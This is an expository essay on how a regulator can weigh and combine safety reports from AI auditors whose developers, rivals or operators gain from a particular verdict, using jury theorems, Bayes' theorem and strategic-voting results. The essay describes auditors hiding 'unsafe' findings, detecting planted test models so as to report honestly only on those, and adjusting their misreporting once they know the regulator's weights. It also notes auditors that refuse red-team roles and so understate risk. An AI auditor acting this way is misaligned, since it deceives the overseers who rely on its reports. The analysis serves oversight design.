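# Combining Reports from AI Auditors with Conflicting Interests

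## The decision, the auditors and what they stand to gain

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company behind it, on behalf of people who cannot examine it themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of the most capable systems as outsiders' verification of developers' safety and security claims, using information the public does not have. Much of that information stays confidential and takes expertise to interpret, so whoever acts on an audit normally receives a conclusion and little of the evidence. When several auditors report on the same system and some of them stand to gain from one conclusion, the decision-maker has to judge how much to trust each report and how to combine them. The Marquis de Condorcet studied the case of honest reporters in 1785, when he asked how often the majority of a jury would be right. Economists and political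 scientists later asked what changes when the jurors or advisers have interests of their own.

### The regulator's problem

Suppose a regulator must approve or refuse a new AI model. The numbers in this example are invented and will be used throughout. Before anyone reports, the regulator puts the probability that the model is unsafe at 0.3. It refuses any model for which that probability is above 0.25, its *decision threshold*. The threshold depends on how bad the regulator thinks each mistake would be. Here, it considers approving an unsafe model three times as bad as refusing a safe one. At a probability of 0.25, the expected losses from approving (0.25 × 3) and from refusing (0.75 × 1) are equal, and above 0.25 refusing has the lower expected loss. With no other information, the regulator refuses the model, since 0.3 exceeds 0.25.

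An auditor privately receives a *signal* about the model, either "unsafe" or "safe", which is correct with probability 0.8 whether the model is safe or not. It then sends the regulator a *report*, which need not match the signal. If it does match, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that the model is unsafe. The odds that the model is unsafe start at 3 to 7. An "unsafe" signal is four times as probable when the model is unsafe (0.8) as when it is safe (0.2), and this *likelihood ratio* of 4 multiplies the odds to 12 to 7, a probability of 0.63. A "safe" signal divides the odds by 4, giving 3 to 28, a probability of 0.10. The regulator refuses at 0.63 and approves at 0.10. A single honest auditor can therefore turn a refusal into an approval, and so can a single dishonest one if the regulator believes it is honest.

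### Who audits, and who gains

An *AI auditor* is an AI system that examines another AI system and reports on it. The *auditee* is the system being examined, or the company responsible for it. AI auditors already do this kind of work. *AuditBench* (2026) is a benchmark for what its researchers call investigator agents, which are language models with tools for probing another model. The researchers implanted hidden behaviours in the benchmark's 56 models for the agents to find. There are 14 kinds of behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. Petri, a framework that Fronsdal and colleagues built in 2025, has an auditor model invent scenarios, simulate the target's tools, and question the target over many turns.

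It matters who built the auditor on the regulator's panel, because it may come from the auditee's own developer. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents for serious misuse, reports that Marks and colleagues used their automated auditing agents in the pre-release testing of Claude Opus 4, a model by the AI company Anthropic. A developer whose auditor assesses its own model gains from approval, through sales and an earlier release. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework".

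A rival may also have built the auditor. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its in-house tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) released its own in parallel. The models were already public, so no approval depended on the results. If one had, each company could have gained if the other's model had been refused, though a company that expects its competitor to test it next year may also have reasons to be lenient.

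The panel may also include an *audit organisation*, a group of people who audit AI systems, often using AI auditors as tools. It has no model of its own to sell, but it has clients. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that a developer may pick its auditors from a narrow circle, and that auditors may have conflicting financial incentives about whether to publish a model's shortcomings.

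An AI auditor is distinct from its developer and from its *operator*, the party that runs it and can instruct it. An audit organisation might rent a model from the auditee's developer, write its own instructions for it, and send the regulator a summary of the model's output. The developer's interest could then influence the report through the model's training, and the organisation's interest could influence it through the instructions or the choice of which runs to pass on. This could happen even if the AI auditor had no interests of its own. Where the theory assigns a payoff to an auditor, the payoff may belong to the developer or the operator, and the regulator is concerned with whether it biases the report.

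### Two kinds of payoff bias

Interests of this sort come in two forms, which respond to different remedies. An auditor has an *outcome bias* if it cares about the decision, as the regulator does, but has a different decision threshold. Suppose the auditee's developer wants approval unless the probability of "unsafe" is above 0.7. After an "unsafe" signal the probability is 0.63, so the regulator would refuse and the developer would approve, and an auditor serving the developer has a reason to report "safe". A rival with a threshold of 0.05 has a reason to report "unsafe", because the probability is still 0.10 after a "safe" signal. But a different threshold does not always give a motive to misreport. If the developer's threshold were 0.5, it would agree with the regulator on refusal after an "unsafe" signal and approval after a "safe" one, so if there were only one auditor, the developer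 would lose nothing from an honest report.

A *report-linked payoff* is a gain or loss that depends on what the auditor reports, regardless of what anyone then decides. An audit organisation has one if it expects to lose its next contract for reporting "unsafe", and so does an auditor that collects a bounty for every flaw it claims to find. An auditor can have both kinds of bias, for instance by holding shares in the company that hires it.

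The two differ when a report is not *pivotal*, that is, when it would not change the decision given all the other reports. An auditor with only an outcome bias then has nothing to gain by misreporting, but the organisation worried about its contract still does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* makes a related distinction between voters who care about the collective decision and voters who care about the act of voting itself, such as being sincere. In a large group any one vote is seldom pivotal, so even a small concern about how one votes can outweigh concern about the decision. The entry gives this as a reason to expect sincere votes. For an auditor whose client rewards "safe" reports, the same effect discourages sincerity, and more so as the panel grows.

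### How a report can mislead

Suppose the model is unsafe but an auditor reports "safe". The most common explanation may be that the auditor honestly reported a signal that was wrong, as one in five are here. *ANCHOR* argues that existing AI auditors tend to err in this direction when a test requires them to play a malicious user. They either refuse to take part or fail to draw out the harmful behaviour, so their estimates of risk are too low. Human auditors can err the same way. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that auditors without the knowledge or capacity to test properly may pass more than they can justify.

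Two auditors who never communicate can also make the same error because something influenced them both. *Jury Theorems* lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared circumstances as common causes of shared error, and notes that the correlations they produce are usually positive, so one auditor's mistake makes another's more likely. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes practitioners who worked with auditing agents and wanted to know whether the attack generator reflected current techniques and how reliable the failure detector was. If three auditors use the same outdated attack generator, they could all miss the same flaw, and the regulator would see three "safe" reports.

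Deliberate misreporting is a different case, in which the signal was "unsafe" but someone who gains from approval kept that out of the report. This may be the operator, who can leave out a finding that the AI auditor got right. The regulator sees "safe" in all of these cases and usually cannot tell them apart from a single report. It can work out how a panel would perform if honest error were the only problem, and then ask which part of that calculation fails when some misreporting is deliberate.

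### What honest auditors could achieve

Condorcet's jury theorem is the starting point. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, state it with five assumptions. The voters choose independently of one another. They all have the same probability $p$ of choosing correctly. The group decides by simple majority. There are exactly two alternatives, one of them correct. And before anyone votes, the two are equally likely to be the correct one. For an odd number of voters $N$, with $m = (N+1)/2$ votes needed for a majority, the probability that the majority is right is

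$$P_N = \sum_{h=m}^{N} \binom{N}{h} p^h (1-p)^{N-h}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, this probability rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. If $p$ is below one half, it falls towards 0. When three auditors are each right with probability 0.8, the majority is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which gives a total probability of 0.896. With five auditors, the probability is 0.942.

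The regulator's problem does not quite fit these assumptions, since its prior is 0.3 and its two possible mistakes do not cost the same. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, cover this wider case: one decision-maker, any number of consultants whose accuracies may differ, any prior and any payoffs. Write $x_i = +1$ if auditor $i$ reports "unsafe" and $-1$ if it reports "safe". Let $q$ be the prior probability of "unsafe" and $k$ the cost of approving an unsafe model divided by the cost of refusing a safe one. The best rule is to refuse whenever

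$$\sum_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\,x_i \;+\; \ln\frac{q}{1-q} \;+\; \ln k \;>\; 0.$$

For the regulator, the prior contributes ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 and the costs contribute ln 3 = 1.10, which leaves 0.25 in favour of refusal. Each report moves the sum by ln 4 = 1.39 in one direction or the other, so the 0.25 can never overturn a majority, even of one. The regulator should therefore follow the majority, and refuse if an even number of auditors tie. A lone auditor with accuracy below about 0.56 would not be worth consulting, because its report would move the sum by less than 0.25 and the regulator would refuse whatever it reported.

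A larger honest panel brings considerable gains. In the table, refusing one safe model counts as a loss of 1 and approving one unsafe model as a loss of 3.

| Honest auditors | Probability of the correct decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always refuse) | 0.300 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.09 |
| 13 | 0.993 | 0.01 |

Real auditors will not be equally good, and then a simple majority wastes information. The term $\ln(p_i/(1-p_i))$ in the rule above is the weight that each report deserves. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, illustrate it with five people whose accuracies are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one of the best two gives a correct decision with probability 0.900. A simple majority of all five does worse, at 0.877. The optimal weights are 2.20 for each strong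 member and 0.41 for each weak one, and they give 0.927. In practice these weights mean that the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the three weak ones settle the matter when they do not. (The paper prints its logarithms as natural ones although they are to base 10. This does no harm there, because only the ratios between weights matter, but the base has to be the same throughout once the prior and the costs enter the sum.)

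Grofman and colleagues describe the weighting rule as in effect a restatement of Bayes' theorem. Each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so adding the weights is the same as multiplying the odds by 4 or by 9 for each report. An auditor's weight therefore depends on its own accuracy and not on the rest of the panel. The weight is zero when accuracy is exactly one half and negative when accuracy is lower. A negative weight amounts to reversing the auditor's vote, as Romaniega Sancho (2021) remarks in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. An auditor's reports are thus equally useful whether it is reliably right or reliably wrong, provided the regulator knows which.

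That condition is hard to meet. When nobody knows the accuracies, Grofman and colleagues suggest estimating them from how often each member agrees with the majority. This is reasonable for honest and independent auditors, but on a panel where most members lean the same way, it would give those members the most weight.

Honest error doesn't violate the benchmark's assumptions as long as the regulator knows how often it occurs, because the weights allow for it. The leniency that *ANCHOR* describes requires one change to the rule, which assumes that an auditor is equally accurate on safe and unsafe models. An auditor that misses many flaws but raises few false alarms needs a separate likelihood ratio for each of its two possible reports.

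When auditors share errors, they are no longer independent, and extra auditors add less than the table shows. In an example from Grofman and colleagues, voters each have an accuracy of 0.6 and copy one leader a fifth of the time. Their majority also has an accuracy of only 0.6, however many voters there are.

The five listed assumptions omit another, that auditors report their signals truthfully, and deliberate misreporting breaks it. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), an early paper on these rules, covers only individuals "with identical objectives". Even identical objectives do not guarantee sincere votes, because a voter may reason strategically about when its vote will count. Once a report can differ from the signal, the 0.8 is the accuracy of the auditor's signal, but not necessarily of its reports. An auditor that reports "safe" about every model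 would be right about 70% of models like this one, and a regulator that put 0.7 into the formula would give it a weight of 0.85. The right weight is zero, because the report is equally probable whether the model is safe or not. A report from an auditor that misreports only sometimes should get a weight between zero and full weight. If several auditors misreport for the benefit of the same funder, the independence assumption may fail too.

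## Weighing a report by the incentives behind it

An auditor that sometimes misreports can still be informative. If the regulator knows how often an auditor misreports and in which direction, it can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much weight to give each report. The calculation is the same as for an honest auditor, except that the regulator considers how probable the report, rather than the signal, would be if the model were safe and if it were unsafe.

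### Known rates of misreporting

Suppose an auditor working for the auditee's developer reports half of its "unsafe" signals as "safe" and never alters a "safe" signal. If the model is unsafe, the auditor gets an "unsafe" signal with probability 0.8 and passes it on half the time, so it reports "unsafe" with probability 0.4. If the model is safe, it gets a mistaken "unsafe" signal with probability 0.2 and reports "unsafe" with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio for an "unsafe" report is 0.4/0.1 = 4, the same as for an honest auditor, because hiding half of the signals halves both probabilities.

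The "safe" report loses most of its force. If the model is unsafe, the auditor reports "safe" after a mistaken signal (0.2) or after hiding a correct one (0.4), which makes 0.6. If the model is safe, the two terms are 0.8 and 0.1, which makes 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, where an honest auditor's would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For an auditor that hides any share $h$ of its "unsafe" signals, short of all of them, the ratios are

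$$\text{"unsafe"}: \frac{0.8(1-h)}{0.2(1-h)} = 4, \qquad \text{"safe"}: \frac{0.2+0.8h}{0.8+0.2h}.$$

The second ratio rises from 0.25 when $h = 0$ to 1 when $h = 1$, at which point a "safe" report is worthless.

If a rival's auditor has the opposite bias and turns half of its "safe" signals into "unsafe" reports, its "safe" report is still as strong as the signal behind it, but its "unsafe" report is weak evidence.

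| Auditor | Reports "unsafe" if the model is unsafe | Reports "unsafe" if the model is safe | Likelihood ratio of "unsafe" | Likelihood ratio of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Developer-side | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Rival's | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Suppose three auditors report on one model. Two are developer-side auditors that each independently hide half of their "unsafe" signals, and both report "safe". The third is unbiased and reports "unsafe". A majority vote approves the model. So does a regulator that applies Bayes' theorem but treats every auditor as unbiased, because the odds that the model is unsafe fall from 3/7 to 3/7 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.107, a probability of 0.10. With the corrected ratios, the odds are 3/7 × 0.67 × 0.67 × 4 = 0.76, a probability of 0.43. The regulator then refuses approval, because this is well above the threshold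 of 0.25.

The regulator can decide correctly without knowing $h$ exactly. The probability equals 0.25 when $h$ is about 0.21, so the regulator should refuse if it believes each developer-side auditor hides more than about a fifth of its "unsafe" signals.

### Reports against interest

An "unsafe" report from the developer's auditor goes against the developer's interest, and a "safe" report from the rival's auditor goes against the rival's. In the table, each of these reports deserves the same weight as an honest auditor's, and much more than a report in the other direction from the same auditor. They could deserve more weight than an honest auditor's report only if the evidence came in degrees.

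Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, model such a case with newspapers that endorse presidential candidates. Each newspaper receives a noisy signal of how much better one candidate is than the other, and endorses the Democrat if the signal exceeds the newspaper's own threshold $p$, which is higher for newspapers that lean to the right. Readers know the threshold but not the signal. After a Democratic endorsement, their estimate of the Democrat's relative quality rises in proportion to

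$$\lambda(p) = \frac{\phi(p)}{1-\Phi(p)},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. This factor is 0.80 for a neutral newspaper ($p = 0$), 1.53 for one that leans right by one standard deviation and 0.29 for one that leans left by as much. The right-leaning newspaper's endorsement is the most informative because only strong evidence could have produced it. An AI auditor with an outcome bias may behave in this way. If it reports "unsafe" only when it thinks the probability of "unsafe" exceeds 0.7, its "unsafe" report implies graver findings than the same word from an auditor with the regulator's threshold.

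Knight and Chiang tested the prediction using a daily survey that questioned 32,014 newspaper readers before the elections of 2000 and 2004. They compared readers interviewed before their newspaper's endorsement with those interviewed after it. They estimated that surprising endorsements, such as the Denver Post's for Al Gore in 2000, won over about 3% of readers. Endorsements from the New York Times, which their model gave a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat, won over less than 1%. When they counted all endorsements alike, regardless of credibility, they found no significant effect. The evidence is modest, because the main result was only marginally significant once they allowed each newspaper's readers a separate trend, but it suggests that ordinary readers discount predictable advice roughly as the model predicts.

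A biased adviser can therefore be worth consulting, and the direction of its bias matters. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, shows that a rational decision-maker should sometimes practise "selective exposure" by seeking out sources that share its leaning. This applies to the regulator, which refuses by default, so a report is useful only if it can justify an approval. A "safe" report from the rival does this better than one from the developer. If the regulator could consult only one auditor, its expected loss would be 0.51 with the rival and 0.61 with the developer, compared with 0.32 with an honest auditor and 0.70 with none. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where a leader can learn about a policy's harms from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation in a way that they cannot from a neutral adviser's.

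### When the regulator does not know the rates

The regulator will usually have at best a rough idea of an auditor's misreporting rate. If it is weighing a single report, it can use the average of the rates it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose it thinks the developer is equally likely to have told its auditor to hide every "unsafe" signal or none. The average rate is then one half, so the likelihood ratio of a "safe" report is still 0.67.

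Using the average rate twice for two auditors from the same developer is a mistake, because the same instruction may cover both. If it does, they both report "safe" with probability 0.52 when the model is unsafe (the average of 0.2² and 1) and 0.82 when it is safe (the average of 0.8² and 1). The ratio for the pair is then 0.63, compared with 0.44 if they hid signals independently, so the second "safe" report adds almost nothing to the first. In the worked case, using the ratio for a shared instruction raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.43 to 0.52. An "unsafe" report from either auditor would be informative about both auditors, because one told to hide everything could not have sent it.

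*Truth and Deception* (2026) builds on Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) to model reports to a market from a sender whose stake is uncertain. Only the sender knows how much it gains from a higher price, so the audience has to guess how far the report reflects that gain. The more the sender's possible stake varies, the more uncertainty remains after the report. Stricter enforcement reduces this uncertainty.

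A regulator that cannot put probabilities on the rates may still know an upper limit. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who must decide how much discretion to give an agent and knows only the largest bias the agent could have. A rule designed for that bias protects the principal in the worst case, whatever the state and even if the true bias is smaller. Delegating discretion differs from reading a report, but a regulator can apply the same caution. If the developer's auditors hide at most half of their "unsafe" signals, a regulator that assumes they hide exactly half will never approve a model that it would have refused had it known the true rate. But it will refuse some models it ought to approve. In the worked case, if both auditors were honest, the right figure would be 0.10 and the refusal would be a mistake.

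Uncertainty about the direction of a bias weakens both "unsafe" and "safe" reports. If the auditor is equally likely to be the developer's or the rival's, the likelihood ratios are 1.86 for "unsafe" and 0.54 for "safe". Neither report is as strong as an honest one, because the regulator cannot tell which goes against the auditor's interest. Suspicion can even reverse the effect of a report. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, consider how negative information about a candidate could improve a rational voter's already good opinion of them. An "unsafe" report would reassure the regulator only if it were more probable when the model is safe than when it is unsafe. That could happen if a rival attacked safe models hardest because they threatened its sales most.

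### Estimating how an auditor reports

The regulator could try to learn the rates from an auditor's record. The simplest method is to look at how often the auditor reports "safe", which doesn't require knowing which past models were unsafe. If 30% of models are unsafe, an honest auditor reports "safe" about 62% of the time, the developer's auditor about 81% and the rival's about 31%. Knight and Chiang used this method to estimate some newspapers' leanings from their endorsements in up to ten earlier elections. They had to leave out newspapers that had always endorsed the same party, because the method gives no finite estimate for them. The method also assumes that every auditor faces a similar mix of cases. A developer's auditor that reports "safe" 81% of the time may simply have examined safer models.

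Comparing past reports with the truth would avoid this problem, but the regulator is more likely to learn the truth about models it approves. An approved model may later cause harm that exposes a false "safe" report, while a refused model is never deployed, so its use can't show that an "unsafe" report was wrong. The regulator can instead test auditors on models it already knows to be unsafe. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) describes how crowdsourcing researchers detect unreliable workers in a similar way, with "golden standard" tasks to which the manager already knows the answer. For AI auditors, these could be models with implanted flaws, like those in *AuditBench*. An honest auditor would report "unsafe" on 80% of such models and the developer's auditor on 40%. If the regulator uses 20 of these models and trusts any auditor that flags at least 13, it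 will wrongly distrust about 3% of honest auditors and wrongly trust about 2% of auditors that hide half the flaws they find. With only ten models and a pass mark of six, it would wrongly trust about 17% of the auditors that hide half.

A poor score does not show whether the auditor is dishonest or incompetent, but the regulator can weight its reports without knowing which, because the likelihood ratio depends only on how often each report occurs when the model is unsafe and when it is safe. To estimate how often each report occurs for safe models, the regulator would need to plant safe models as well. It matters a great deal whether the auditor treats planted cases like real ones. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a paper on panels of language models that score other models' answers, points out that correcting a judge's scores with labelled examples assumes that its bias is stable.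 An auditor that recognises a planted case can report honestly on it, because the developer has nothing to gain there, and still hide flaws in the developer's products.

Guo and Kong note that when the true answers aren't known, researchers fall back on statistical models such as Dawid and Skene's, which infers both the answers and each worker's error rates from the pattern of agreement among workers. Agreement is weaker evidence when several auditors serve the same interest.

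The same weakness affects a proposal to appoint a further judge. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) studies judges who set the weights of experts' votes but do not vote themselves. In its main model, a judge estimates an expert's accuracy as the probability that the expert agrees with the judge. Any judge who is right more than half the time will rank the experts correctly and give positive weight to exactly those who are better than chance. In one example, the experts have accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A simple majority is right with probability 0.82, the best possible weighting gives 0.90, and the weights set by a judge with an accuracy of 0.6 give 0.898. In simulations where everyone was better than chance, adding one judge improved panels of two or more, and further judges brought no further improvement. Taking an expert off the panel to serve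 as judge often made results worse, especially when some candidates for the role were worse than chance.

These results assume that experts err independently and equally in both directions, but the developer-side auditors do not. An honest judge with an accuracy of 0.8 would agree with an honest auditor 68% of the time and with a developer-side auditor 65% of the time. It would give them weights of 0.75 and 0.62 respectively, and in the worked case the two "safe" reports would prevail. The error comes from giving each auditor a single weight for both of its possible reports, when a developer-side auditor's "unsafe" should get far more weight than its "safe". A judge as biased towards the developer as these auditors would do even worse. It would agree with them 73% of the time and with the honest auditor 65% of the time, so it would give the biased auditors the larger weights.

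### Rules for an unknown minority of adversaries

Other rules don't need estimates of each auditor's bias. They assume that some number of auditors may report anything, that the rest are honest, and that nobody knows which are which. Guo and Kong analyse the version closest to the regulator's problem, in which $k$ of the $n$ experts are adversaries who know the truth, see the honest reports and can collude. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. A rule's *regret* is its expected loss minus that of an ideal rule based only on the honest reports and how they are correlated. Guo and Kong look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

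If the loss is the absolute distance between the rule's output and the truth, and adversaries are few enough, the best rule is the truncated mean, which discards the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest reports and averages the rest. Suppose there are five auditors, at most one of them an adversary, and "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0. If three report "unsafe", the rule drops one report of each kind and returns 2/3. A regulator that must either approve or refuse would refuse with probability 2/3. If four or five report "unsafe", it would refuse with certainty.

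The guarantee is modest. With auditors who are right 80% of the time, and counting both mistakes as equally bad, the worst-case regret is

$$0.2 \times \frac{1-\gamma}{1-2\gamma},$$

where $\gamma = k/n$ is the share of adversaries. One adversary in five gives 0.27. At one in four the figure reaches 0.30, which is what the regulator would lose by approving every model without asking anyone. Beyond that point the best rule ignores the reports. (If approving an unsafe model is three times as bad as refusing a safe one, the limit rises to about 35%.) Five honest and independent auditors deciding by majority err only 6% of the time, so much of the 0.27 is the price of preparing for the worst correlations and the worst adversary at once. The regulator also has to know $k$, and the regret grows in proportion to its error about it. In an average case the rule may gain little over an ordinary vote.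 When Guo and Kong added adversaries to a panel of 100 image classifiers, a randomised version of the truncated mean and a simple majority were both right about 96% of the time.

Acharya and colleagues show that if even one judge on a panel sometimes gives corrupted scores, an untrimmed average can be wrong by any amount, however many judges there are. The error is unlimited only if corrupted scores can fall outside the permitted scale, but it can be large even when they can't. They replace the average with the geometric median, the point whose total distance from all the judges' scores is smallest. It tolerates any corrupted minority and, unlike trimming, does not require the regulator to know how large that minority is. They tested it on 13 language-model judges of different sizes, replacing up to half of the scores with corrupted ones. With 30% of scores replaced by random extremes, three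 small judges combined by the geometric median were more accurate than a single model with 18 times as many parameters as the three together. The ordinary average was better when the errors were only unbiased noise.

For yes-or-no reports, the median is the majority view. In the worked case, two of the three auditors served the developer, and the majority approved the model. Acharya and colleagues note that once corrupted judges form a majority, no rule can recover the truth without further assumptions about how they err. The Bayesian calculation reached the right answer because it assumed that the biased auditors hide half of their "unsafe" signals and never invent one.

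A single adversary can make the reports useless to a regulator that does not know how good the honest auditors are. Guo and Kong describe a panel on which one honest expert knows the truth, the other honest experts know only the prior, and each reports a probability. An adversary claims to be certain of the opposite of what the informed expert reports. The regulator then sees one report of "certainly unsafe" and one of "certainly safe", while the rest repeat the prior. It would see the same reports if the truth were reversed, so it can do no better than guess.

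### Auditors who know the weights

The auditor, or whoever runs it, chooses its misreporting rate and can change it after learning how the regulator weighs its reports. The Bayesian method instead treats the rate as a fixed property of the auditor, like the accuracy of its signal. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, work out what an adviser does if it knows the weights and the decision-maker does not allow for this. Suppose the regulator scores risk from 0 to 100 and averages its own estimate of 50 equally with the adviser's. An adviser that wants a final score of 40 recommends 30. If the regulator becomes suspicious and halves the adviser's weight relative to its own, the adviser recommends 20 and the final score is still 40, so the discount has no effect.

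Liu and Sinchaisri find that the adviser loses this complete control when it is unsure whether the decision-maker will also consult another source, because no single recommendation can produce the adviser's preferred result both with and without the second opinion. The adviser can still shift its recommendation to offset what it expects the other source to recommend.

An auditor that can report only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot exaggerate, but it can hide flaws more often. Suppose the regulator consults only the developer's auditor and has correctly estimated that it hides half of its "unsafe" signals. A "safe" report lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 0.30 to 0.22, and the regulator approves. Once the developer knows this, it can have the auditor hide every "unsafe" signal. If the regulator keeps the old weights, it will approve every model, with an expected loss of 0.90,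 compared with 0.70 if it consulted nobody and refused every model. The regulator can rely on an estimated rate to weight reports only if the auditor, knowing the weights, still has no reason to change how often it hides "unsafe" signals.

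## When the auditors' votes decide

A regulator that doubts its own weights could instead announce in advance that the auditors will decide on the model by a binding vote. Each auditor then knows exactly how its report counts, and its best vote depends on how the others will vote. Game theorists predict the outcome by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no voter would gain by changing only its own strategy. The regulator would hope for *sincere* voting, in which each auditor votes as it would if it decided alone. For an auditor with the same threshold as the regulator, that means voting as its signal indicates.

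### Why an auditor with honest aims may vote against its signal

An auditor that cares only about the decision can ignore cases in which its vote doesn't change the outcome. Suppose three auditors share the regulator's threshold of 0.25 and decide by majority. If the other two vote sincerely, an auditor's vote matters only when they split, which means that one received an "unsafe" signal and the other a "safe" one. Those signals cancel, so the probability of "unsafe" is 0.63 or 0.10, depending on the auditor's own signal, just as if it were alone. The auditor therefore votes according to its signal, which makes sincere voting an equilibrium.

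Suppose the regulator approves only if all three auditors vote "safe". A vote is then pivotal only when the other two are both "safe". An auditor with an "unsafe" signal should reason that, if its vote matters, the panel holds two "safe" signals and one "unsafe" one. The probability of "unsafe" is then 0.10, so the auditor should vote "safe". Sincere voting is therefore not an equilibrium under this rule, even though all three auditors want what the regulator wants. A survey, *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999), gives a courtroom version with the same accuracy of 0.8. A juror who privately leans towards innocence votes to convict, because her vote changes the verdict only if the other two jurors both saw evidence of guilt.

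*Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that sincere voting can fail in this way even when every voter prefers the better alternative. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017) summarises the lesson: committees of limited size pool their information fully only under the rule for which sincere voting is an equilibrium.

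Majority rule can give auditors a reason to vote against their own signals. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) gives an example about a housing tax whose numbers would also fit the lenient auditors that *ANCHOR* describes. Suppose each of three auditors gets an "unsafe" signal with probability 0.6 if the model is unsafe and 0.1 if it is safe. Under majority rule, an auditor's vote decides the outcome only when the other two split. If those two vote sincerely, a split is much more probable when the model is unsafe (0.6 × 0.4 against 0.1 × 0.9), so a split is evidence that the model is unsafe. An auditor with a "safe" signal who takes this into account would calculate a 0.34 probability that the model is unsafe, which is high enough to vote "unsafe". Majority rule is wrong for these auditors because they so rarely raise false alarms that the regulator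 should refuse approval if even one of the three finds a flaw. If a single "unsafe" vote blocks approval, sincere voting is an equilibrium again.

Insincere voting need not do harm when all the auditors share an aim. The combination of strategies that serves them best is always an equilibrium, because if one auditor could gain by changing its strategy, all of them would gain, and the original combination would not have been the best. Deng and colleagues add that in their example, a very large group that votes sincerely by majority rule almost always gets the right answer, so neither a single auditor nor a group of them has much to gain by voting differently.

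### Different thresholds and the case against unanimity

The developer's threshold is 0.7 and the rival's is 0.05, but both become more willing to refuse as signs of danger accumulate. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997), in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information*, studied large elections among voters who differ in this way. Each voter has noisy private information about a state of the world that affects everyone. As the electorate grows, the fraction of voters whose vote depends on their private information falls towards zero, because most have leanings that settle their vote beforehand. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that the election still achieves *full aggregation*, meaning that the winner is the same as it would be if all the private information were common knowledge.

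Bias from differing thresholds is mainly a problem for small panels. In the running example, if a panel of three pooled its signals, the regulator and the developer would disagree only when "unsafe" signals outnumbered "safe" ones by exactly one, which puts the probability that the model is unsafe at 0.63. That happens for 18% of models with three signals but only about 0.15% with 21, because the probability then nearly always falls above both thresholds or below both.

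Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that elections generally fail to aggregate information fully if voters are uncertain about the distribution from which one another's preferences come. An auditor can learn from a tie only if it knows roughly how many of its colleagues lean towards the developer, so undisclosed interests on a panel can damage even the votes of auditors with no such interests. Under the theorem, the margin is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because a candidate who needs a given percentage to win gets very close to that percentage in equilibrium. A narrow vote therefore need not mean that the voters had serious doubts.

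In 1998 the same two researchers showed that full aggregation also depends on the voting rule. Large juries achieve it under any rule that requires a fixed share of votes to convict, except unanimity. Their jurors have a common threshold for conviction and independent signals, and they vote simultaneously without talking first. Under unanimity, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant does not approach zero as the jury grows, even though any juror can prevent a conviction. A juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote to convict, and jurors who reason about that case vote to convict even when their own evidence of guilt is weak. According to the 1999 survey, if 12 jurors want to convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 0.9, unanimity leads to more convictions of the innocent and more acquittals of the guilty than a simple majority of seven.

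Under a unanimity rule, the regulator would approve only if every auditor voted "safe". In the symmetric equilibrium, an auditor with a "safe" signal always votes "safe", and one with an "unsafe" signal votes "safe" just often enough that auditors with that signal are indifferent between the two votes.

| Auditors | "Unsafe" signals voted as "safe" (unanimity) | Unsafe models approved (unanimity) | Safe models refused (unanimity) | Rate of either error (majority) |
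|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| 11 | 76% | 10% | 42% | 1% |
| 21 | 87% | 10% | 42% | 0.1% |

On a panel of three auditors, unanimity approves fewer unsafe models than majority rule but refuses many safe ones. With 11 auditors, it both approves more unsafe models and refuses more safe ones than majority rule does. Sincere voting would not fix this, because 11 sincere auditors would all vote "safe" for only 9% of safe models.

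### Auditors who want the wrong decision

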